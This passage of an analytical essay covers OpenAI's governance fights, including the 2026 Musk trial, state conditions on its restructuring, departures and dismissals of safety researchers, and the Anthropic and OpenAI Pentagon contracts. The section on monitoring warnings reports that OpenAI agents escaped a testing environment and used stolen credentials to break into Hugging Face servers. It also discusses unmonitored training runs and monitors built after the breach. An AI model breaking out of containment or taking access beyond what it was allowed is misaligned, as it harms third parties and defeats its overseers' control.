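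The witnesses against Altman weren't all on the board's side. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati accused him of "creating chaos" by telling one person one thing and another the opposite. Yet she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors to justify themselves. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence needs more support than Murati's, though Murati was running a competing start-up by the time she testified.

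### Does profit endanger safety or pay for it?

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded the competitor xAI in 2023, and sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, later adding Microsoft as a defendant. He said the defendants had turned a charity to which he had given $38 million into a business that enriched its insiders. In October 2025, while the case was pending, OpenAI finished converting its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that may make unlimited profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

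Musk told the jury that the way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, and that those building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether running an AI company for profit creates a safety risk, Musk agreed that it creates "some safety risk" and that xAI has the same one, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported. He said he had no objection to profit-making AI companies as such, only to turning a charity into one. That objection is about a broken promise, and its strength doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous.

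Altman answered that only a profit-making structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also made a safety argument about control, testifying that OpenAI existed partly because its founders thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". In 2017 Musk had wanted to run the proposed for-profit company himself and had at first suggested that he hold 90% of the shares. When the others asked what would happen if he died, he said that perhaps control should pass to his children. Musk told the jurors that he had expected new investors to dilute his majority quickly.

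Each case rests on a factual claim that the trial did little to test. Musk's case assumes that investors push a company to take risks it would otherwise avoid. This is plausible, and Campbell described a company that shifted its focus from research towards products while she worked there. But when Savitt asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk replied in effect that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Asked whether he had looked at the safety documents on its website, he said he didn't think they had credibility. On that view, no test result could count in OpenAI's favour. This is close to what Stevenson called a persuasive definition, because it builds "non-profit" into the meaning of "safe".

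For the defence, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an OpenAI director since August 2024, said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Altman added that if OpenAI held back some research for a safety reason, Microsoft would have no right to sell it either. Kolter knows the procedures better than Musk does, but he joined the board after most of the events in dispute, and the number of safety staff shows little about how often the company followed their advice.

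Altman's position depends on the claim that building the most powerful models makes the world safer. Nobody at the trial seriously disputed that building them takes more money than donors usually give. Molo suggested that OpenAI could have raised donations as universities do, and cited more than $3 billion that Stanford had raised in a year. Altman replied that nothing he could have done would have put much more than $200 billion into a non-profit, which was roughly the value of the foundation's stake by then. Neither figure shows whether the money improved safety. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products need enormous computing power, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI didn't need Microsoft's billions if it could have served humanity by studying the risks of other people's models, but it probably did if it had to be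 at the frontier. Altman's funding argument supports his safety claim only if the frontier would be more dangerous without OpenAI.

Musk had made that kind of claim himself. Brockman testified that at the 2018 meeting Musk said he would not work on safety because the important thing was to catch up with Google. Brockman recalled that Musk saw "no purpose" in having the sheep dictate safety if the wolves didn't. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion and Achiam's more than $50 million, so both had a lot to lose if Musk won. Their accounts agree on the gist, however, and the argument is familiar. It justified putting speed first in 2018, but by 2026 Musk was saying that OpenAI's commercial drive made the company unsafe.

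Critics inside the field sided with Musk on the conversion without necessarily trusting him. Fortune (2025) reported on a brief that twelve former employees filed in the case, which included the charge that the company had always used its charter and mission "as a facade" to manipulate its workforce and the public. OpenAI replied that its mission would stay the same and that it was adopting the same corporate structure as Anthropic, where some of these former employees now worked. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks Anthropic is safer because of its structure, but it doesn't answer people who gave money or years of work to a charity on the understanding that it would remain one.

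### What the court refused to decide

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept most of this away from the jury. Musk's lawyers had hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for warning about uncontrolled AI, as an expert witness. The judge ruled that he could not discuss catastrophe or human extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she told the lawyers, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's lawyer Molo objected that it was ironic for OpenAI to say it was about AI safety while trying to keep the jury from hearing about extinction, which he called a real risk. The judge replied that it was also ironic that Musk was developing the same technology. She gave Musk a similar warning after he told the jury that in the worst case AI "kills everyone".

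Russell testified about other harms, including racial and gender bias, job losses, misinformation and psychological harm to chatbot users, and said that the race between companies was itself a risk, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The only sense of "safety" that the jury was not allowed to hear about was catastrophic risk, which is the main subject of frontier safety frameworks. It did hear about bias, which most of those frameworks leave out. The judge was right that the legal question was whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, which doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

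Musk also fought to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial and lost, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages, made sexual images of adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children. During Musk's first days on the stand, Savitt only touched on this record, suggesting that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading something racist doesn't make a person racist. He also seemed not to know what a "safety card" was. The term is an informal name for the document in which a company reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, and xAI publishes its own as "model cards". xAI's record damaged Musk's claim to be suing for safety's sake, though it didn't make OpenAI any safer.

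On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which had time limits of two and three years. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case, saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. That evidence included Musk's own post from September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to a language model, that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk told the court that Altman had reassured him afterwards, and that thinking someone might steal your car is not the same as someone stealing it.

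Because the claims were late, the jurors didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, as Fortune (2026) noted. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI can truthfully say that it won, but the verdict doesn't support a claim that the restructuring was safe or even lawful.

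### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

American non-profits describe their mission every year in a public tax form. In its filing for 2022, OpenAI added the word "safely" to its mission, which was now to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024 omits the word, and the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Critics have treated the omission as an admission that OpenAI had become less committed to safety.

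The removal of "safely" is weak evidence for that. OpenAI had used nearly the same shorter sentence in its 2018 charter, and Bret Taylor, the new chairman, repeated it in March 2024 when he announced the WilmerHale findings. Whoever filled in the form may have copied the standard version. The changes in wording also ran opposite to the company's conduct. "Safely" was in the mission for 2022, the year of the unreviewed test in India, and for 2023, the year the board dismissed Altman. It was missing for 2024, the year OpenAI set up a safety and security committee led by board members.

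Another deletion in the same revision is more informative. The old version described the mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and Musk used nearly the same phrase on the witness stand. OpenAI could hardly have kept those words while asking two states to let it restructure for investors. This deletion matches a change that anyone can confirm from other documents, but no comparable evidence confirms that the company gave up on safety when it dropped "safely".

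A change of wording can prove what an organisation was willing to say about itself in a given year. It can also leave a donor or state official with less to quote if they later try to hold the charity to its purpose. It can't show why someone made the change or whether anybody at the company behaved differently afterwards. Evidence of that would have to come from drafts of the form or from a decision that came out differently.

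### The conditions that two states attached

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to, in return for commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, recalled that OpenAI had originally planned a typical public benefit corporation alongside a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. Under the agreements, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors. It also holds about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

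Four of the conditions bear directly on safety:

- On "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests or anything else. This is in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can oversee and review the company's technology, and can stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
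- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also sit on the company's board.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. This condition and the one before it appear in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The last two are easy to check, because two directors either sit on only one board or they don't, and the deadline was the end of October 2026. The power to stop a release is easy to check once the committee has used it. If the committee never does, outsiders won't know whether every product was fine or the committee was too timid to stop one.

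The mission-only rule is the most ambitious of the four and the hardest to enforce. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions in the two agreements and called this one the most important. Directors who approve a risky model for the sake of the share price would breach a legal duty. But the rule applies only to "safety and security issues", so somebody has to decide which choices qualify, and a director could treat a chatbot's launch date as purely commercial. Also, the mission is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and Altman testified that OpenAI needs commercial revenue to achieve it. A director who believes that can favour an early launch without considering shareholders. The rule therefore forbids directors from acting on Tom's argument out of greed but not out of sincere belief, and outsiders can't tell which motive a director has.

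Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the *Inquirer* that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of the non-profit ever imposing its values on the business. The one apparent exception came in November 2023, when the non-profit's board used its strongest power but had to reverse itself four days later because the staff and the largest investor refused to go along. The new conditions are better written than the old structure and give the attorneys general grounds to sue. But staff and investors could still refuse to go along if the committee blocked an important product.

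### Which disagreements were these?

Sorted by the tests for meaning, fact, tolerable risk and authority, the main disputes come out like this:

| What people disputed | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Altman misinform the board about safety reviews? | Fact | Board minutes and the joint safety board's list of approvals |
| Is a false report about a review a "safety concern"? | Meaning | Replacing the phrase with "dangerous product" or "unreliable check" |
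| Was his conduct bad enough to dismiss him? | Tolerable risk | An agreed standard for how reliable a chief executive's safety reports must be |
| Could the board risk the company's collapse? | Authority | Rules that staff and investors had accepted before the crisis |
| Does profit make AI more dangerous? | Fact | Comparing what companies with different structures did when a safety review delayed a product |
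| Could OpenAI turn its subsidiary into an ordinary profit-making company? | Authority | A court ruling on the merits, which Musk's late filing prevented |

The dispute over meaning is the easiest to clear up. Toner could accept WilmerHale's sentence about product safety and still say that she voted to dismiss a man who had misinformed her about safety reviews. The factual question about Altman is narrower than it looks, because he has said that he didn't mean to deceive anyone, and that could be true even if the board received false information.

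The fights over OpenAI were more about who would control it than the speeches about safety suggest. In 2017 Musk was willing to have a for-profit OpenAI with himself in control, and the other founders refused. In 2019 they set one up without him, and he eventually sued over what it became. Musk can point to a real difference, since the early investments had capped returns and the later structure did not. But neither Musk nor Altman objected to a profit-making company in 2017. Altman has testified that Musk's demand for total control made him extremely uncomfortable.

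## What do people who leave or are dismissed over safety allege?

At least seven people who worked on AGI safety left OpenAI between November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, and May 2024, according to a Vox investigation that The Decoder summarised. Five resigned and OpenAI dismissed the other two. More departures followed in 2026, at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Departing employees' allegations differ in how easily an outsider could check them. A company's records show whether a team got the computing power it was promised, and comparing the company's actions with its written rules shows whether it skipped a procedure. Retaliation is harder to establish because it depends on why a manager made a decision. The hardest complaint to check is that safety has lost priority in general, since companies seldom say how much priority it should have.

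### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported that both men resigned within hours of each other ten months later. Leike said a few days later that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

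That same month, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. Their account fits what Leike said under his own name.

It's less clear that OpenAI broke its promise, because 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount. Suppose it had secured 100 units. It then owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year on average. If the company grew until it was using 500 units a year, it could keep the promise with 1% of its computing power. It could also give the team almost nothing for three years and the rest in the fourth. On that reading, refusing requests in the first ten months didn't break the promise, though dissolving the team left it unclear who would receive the remaining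 computing power.

Altman restated the pledge in the summer of 2024, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said all along, but the original pledge was for research on controlling superintelligence. The new wording covers whatever the company counts as safety, which might include training ChatGPT to refuse requests for bomb recipes. Records of chip use could show whether OpenAI met either version, but somebody would first have to decide which computing jobs count as safety efforts to check the new one.

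### Warnings about monitoring

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, for information they needed to complete a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

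Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives' answer was that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. This account comes from an October letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats, who cited *The New York Times*, as reported in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from one of them.

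Later findings support the two employees. METR's review of OpenAI found that some training runs had gone unmonitored. OpenAI said in October that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead. This result probably overstates how much monitoring would have helped at the time, because engineers who build a monitor after a breach know what to look for, but it's still hard to argue that the missing check would have been useless.

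If the report is accurate, the executives didn't deny that monitoring was poor, but they thought the risk didn't justify the delay. So the employees and executives disagreed about how much risk was tolerable, and the executives had the authority to decide.

### Has safety lost priority?

Leike's most quoted complaint is that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to developing AGI but not ready for it. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. By his count, the AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to 16. His figure depends on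 whom he counted, and OpenAI could include people he left out, such as those who work on filters or security.

Critics also point to the teams that OpenAI has closed. After closing its Superalignment team, it dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. In February 2026 it closed its mission alignment team, six or seven people who explained and promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". In August 2026 it split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* calls this the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, not counting mission alignment. It also notes that the company hasn't said who made the decision.

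A team's closure is easy to confirm but hard to interpret. Moving safety researchers into product groups might involve them more in decisions or make them easier to overrule. A better measure would be how many launches the researchers delayed or changed before and after the move. The mission alignment team is the weakest of these examples, since a group that explains the mission doesn't test models.

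The two best-known resignations of autumn 2026 involved similar complaints. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face breach contributed to his decision, although the agents belonged to OpenAI. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. The trade publication Digital Market Reports reported that Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", and that the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

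Robinson is a well-placed witness, because whoever runs the safety reports sees both the test results and how the company describes them. But "broken" doesn't refer to anything an outsider could look up. Nobody can check OpenAI's reply that it slows down when needed, either, unless the company wrote down beforehand what would count as a need.

Public criticism of this kind also comes from people who don't represent the staff as a whole. Those who resign in protest were the most dissatisfied, and colleagues who think safety is going well have little reason to post about it. But former employees usually still have confidentiality obligations, so they may have had specific problems in mind even when their complaints are vague.

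### Can keeping secrets be a safety measure?

One allegation from 2024 was easy to settle because it concerned written terms, so nobody had to weigh Kokotajlo's word against the company's. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The day after Vox first reported on the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI released former staff from the terms after Vox published the documents.

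OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, is still in dispute. The company dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it wasn't clear at first what the two were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast two months later. He said he had written an internal memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he said, he sent the memo to some directors, and the company reprimanded him. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comment. When he asked what in it was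 confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He said OpenAI had told him the security memo was a major reason he was dismissed rather than given a warning. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo was among them, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

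1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff talk about risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected mainly to the fourth. He agreed that the field needed whistleblower protections and public discussion of the risks, but wrote that disclosing a leading AI company's confidential information "can be outright dangerous", even with good intentions. He thought the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they personally judged they should, and that this would damage trust. For years, AI companies had let employees worry publicly about catastrophe on the understanding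 that the employees kept confidential material to themselves. If product managers came to expect leaks, they would stop inviting safety researchers to the meetings where the researchers could do some good.

Achiam is right about some secrets. A stolen model, an unfixed security hole or the prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen could all help someone do harm. Leike even listed confidentiality among the things OpenAI should spend more effort on. But companies also keep information confidential because releasing it would embarrass them or help a competitor. The information in Kahn's report about the Superalignment team's chips was probably confidential in that sense, and it's hard to see whom the report endangered. Chalmers's method would require people to drop the word "sensitive" and say which kind of harm they mean.

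Achiam overstated what the signatories wanted. The fourth principle applies only after other routes have failed, and the signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. He still had a point about authority, because the employee would decide whether the other routes had failed. The second principle answers him better, because a regulator or independent organisation bound to secrecy can learn about a danger without the public, or a hostile government, learning how to exploit it.

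### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that its investigation had confirmed the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

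Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had let the safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the breach, and Korbak was their technical contact. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed a petition calling for pacing.

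On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and mission council. They denied being the source of a leak to *The Information* about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the article had undermined their own attempt to get AI companies to agree limits on such designs. They also denied contacting outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each of them posted separately about the dismissals. NPR and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported these accounts, which can be compared with the letter.

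| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | What could help decide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules | METR's copies of the messages, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The material he sent, and what his managers told him |
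| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | IT requests, mailbox logs and her message to the executive |

Korbak added that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang told the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

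OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also released an internal memo in which a research leader praised their work and denied any retaliation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, but didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken.

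According to reports later in the month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats on the messaging app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin reported that the three maintain they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Some of this is undisputed. OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation. Two of them had worked on the company's most embarrassing incident, and Korbak's job included dealing with METR. Wang had opened an email that wasn't meant for her. OpenAI also says it agrees with what the three recommend, which is that it keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve monitorability and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety experts.

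OpenAI hasn't published the rules they broke, the information they mishandled or the findings of its investigation. This is only weak evidence against the company, because employers rarely publish such findings, and describing a secret to prove someone leaked it would spread it further. The three haven't published what they sent to outsiders either, and their letter doesn't mention Signal or Greenblatt. Disappearing messages could mean they were hiding something, but many people who worry about hackers use them out of habit. Since Redwood had a part in the investigation, some contact with its staff was legitimate. It matters whether OpenAI had cleared Greenblatt for it and what the messages said, though finding out what they said may now depend on people's memories.

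Both sides' main claims could be true. OpenAI may have dismissed the three for breaking information rules, and they may have broken those rules while doing what they thought safety required. When OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about "safety concerns", it appears to mean that it didn't punish anyone for an opinion. The three, however, count close work with outside evaluators as part of safety. OpenAI says the misconduct "goes beyond" sharing information with an evaluator, which presumably means that it included such sharing. If so, the dismissals were partly about safety in the three's sense, even on the company's account.

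The remaining factual question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed other people for the same conduct. It could show an outsider how it has treated, for example, a recruiter who opened an executive's email by mistake, or an engineer who used disappearing messages with a supplier. Retaliation is much more likely if those people only got a warning, while the company's account is probably right if they lost their jobs too. It also matters when the rules were written, because the three say that the policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". People can't break a rule before it exists, although an older rule might have covered the same conduct.

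The dispute is also about who decides what can be shared. Balesni removed the details he considered sensitive before he sent anything out, much as Aschenbrenner says he checked his brainstorming document. OpenAI may think this wasn't his decision to make, which was Achiam's complaint about the Right to Warn letter. But if a company alone decides what evaluators may hear, it can keep them from finding the problems it most wants to hide. Someone independent of both sides could read the messages in confidence and report whether they contained anything dangerous. Bot Mutiny found no report of such a review. The 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal, but as members of the minority party they couldn't compel an answer.

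Even if the dismissals were justified, the three could be right that firing them has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI could find out with an anonymous survey, or by comparing how many concerns staff raised before and after the dismissals. It could also publish clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, as the three asked. That would help whether or not they broke the old rules.

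### Should people who care about safety leave?

On the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind today's AI, published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Many safety researchers disagree and think they can do more good inside these companies.

How dangerous someone thinks AI is doesn't settle who is right in these disputes. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. Coxon, who left Anthropic, also warned of extinction.

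The case for staying holds only if a safety researcher changes what the company does, compared with whoever would take the job instead. Tom's argument for releasing his company's model is similar, but it compares the company with a rival rather than a researcher with a less careful colleague. The case for leaving holds only if staff have little influence over the decisions that matter, while their work helps the company build models faster or look more careful than it is. Leaving also has to achieve something, such as slowing the company down or freeing people to speak and to work for regulators or outside evaluators.

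The record supports each premise in part. Korbak and his colleagues count OpenAI's work with outside auditors in the summer of 2026 among their proudest achievements, and outsiders could hardly have examined the breach without help from inside. But that work followed an embarrassing incident. Before the incident, two employees had asked for better monitoring, which would have caused some delay, and executives turned them down. Leike led a team backed by a public promise but, by his account, still struggled to get computing power. These cases suggest that safety staff have more influence when their advice is easy to follow, or when a scandal has made it harder to ignore. However, outsiders see few of the cases where a private conversation changed a plan, so the public record probably understates what people inside achieve.

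Employees also have more influence when many of them threaten to leave together. A company can replace one researcher, but in November 2023 a threat by nearly all of OpenAI's staff to leave helped reverse a board decision within days. If the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the pacing petition made a similar threat, the company would find it hard to ignore. If they left without getting anything in return, the remaining staff would be those who worry less about the risks.

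Some people who resign join another company that builds frontier models. Leike moved to Anthropic, a choice that makes sense only if Anthropic is more careful or gives safety researchers more influence. Others leave over a single decision. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its contract with the Pentagon. Someone can leave for such a reason without a general view about influence, because the decision crosses a limit they hold. People who stay could set themselves a similar limit by writing down what they expect to change within a year, and leaving if it hasn't.

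## How did the same red lines lead Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon and OpenAI to sign?

On 27 February 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI for every lawful purpose. OpenAI agreed to allow such use of its own AI the same day. Yet both companies said they had the same two red lines. Each said it would not allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, whatever the benefits.

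The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department worked under those bans for two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

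In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead get Claude without the bans by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defence requires.

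### Anthropic's two arguments

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon on 26 February and gave a different main reason for each ban. He defended the weapons ban on the grounds that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets with no human involved, and wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly put soldiers and civilians at risk. He opposed mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values", and thought that where it is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do.

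If a model could identify targets more accurately than trained soldiers do, most of the case for the weapons ban would disappear. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. But the case for the surveillance ban would get stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can watch more people.

The separation isn't perfect. Amodei also argued that autonomous weapons need oversight that doesn't exist yet, and more accurate targeting wouldn't provide it. Anthropic also told the Department by email that surveillance had a reliability problem, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

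Anthropic is well placed to make the reliability argument, since it knows how its own models fail. But Amodei's statement doesn't give an error rate or a test that a model would have to pass, so outsiders can't tell when the weapons ban should end. He offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, but wrote that it had not accepted.

Anthropic has no special expertise on the democratic argument. The harm is a loss of liberty, which Guide 51's definition of safety doesn't cover. The argument is about authority, specifically whether a supplier should go along with a kind of surveillance that the law permits but Congress never considered, until Congress acts. A company can decline to sell something without claiming to make the law, though a refusal by one of very few capable suppliers has some of the effect of a law.

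### What the Department feared

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having the power to forbid them. President Trump posted on 27 February that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He also appealed to safety, writing that Anthropic's terms would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops".

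Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Michael later explained that he was referring to a December meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said that the Department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. Anthropic was offering to relax its rules, but an officer under attack would hardly want to wait for the company's answer.

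The memo also included the complaint that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. Michael said an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised the matter with another supplier. Before the Department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The fear that Anthropic could sabotage a model in mid-operation turned out to be unfounded. Anthropic can't see the Department's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it. To replace the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Department tests before using. Government lawyers stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

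The Department had a better argument, which doesn't assume that anyone at Anthropic was hostile. Thayer (2026) made it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Department in court. He wrote that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". This seems right, because "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" are both imprecise, and a commander needs to know beforehand what a system will do. But that is a reason to write clearer contract terms or switch suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help the Department switch.

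### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company published what it called the relevant contract language, which is narrower than the list.

OpenAI's agreement allows the Department to use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", which is in substance the term Anthropic refused. The use must also be consistent with "operational requirements" and with established safety and oversight protocols, but the Department sets its own operational requirements.

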